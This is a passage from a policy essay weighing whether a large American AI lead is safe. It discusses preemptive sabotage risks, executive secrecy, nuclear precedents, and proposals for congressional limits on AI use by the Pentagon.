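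American restrictions on chips may slow China down, but they give it a reason to build its own and to distrust American offers of cooperation. If Chinese leaders believed that falling behind would leave them defenceless, they might attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. China could judge an attack less risky than waiting without being sure that the United States was about to win, as a state might when it suspects a rival of having a nuclear programme.

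A large lead is safer than a small one only if the leading state uses some of it to improve safety and can convince its rival that it will not use the rest for conquest. Being a democracy does not guarantee either condition. The premise that a large lead is safer is the weakest of the three.

### Would the leader stay accountable?

Aschenbrenner expects American checks and balances to survive, as they survived nuclear weapons, and thinks a government chain of command is safer than leaving such power to the head of a private company. The Anthropic case offers him some support, because a judge blocked a presidential order against the company and it went on criticising the government.

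However, his proposed project would put the most powerful AI under the executive branch and behind strict secrecy, where American oversight is already weakest. Nuclear weapons are also a flawed precedent, because they give a president great power over foreign countries but little over his own. He cannot use them to collect taxes, watch officials or win an election. AI could help with all of these and reduce the number of people whose cooperation he would need to stay in power unlawfully.

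Amodei proposes setting firm limits before the technology becomes more powerful, and he counts AI companies among the possible abusers. Congress could turn such limits into law, give its committees technical staff with security clearances, and require the Pentagon to keep records of how its AI systems choose targets. Those rules would apply to every supplier, whereas Anthropic's two restrictions applied only to Claude, which the Pentagon has now excluded.
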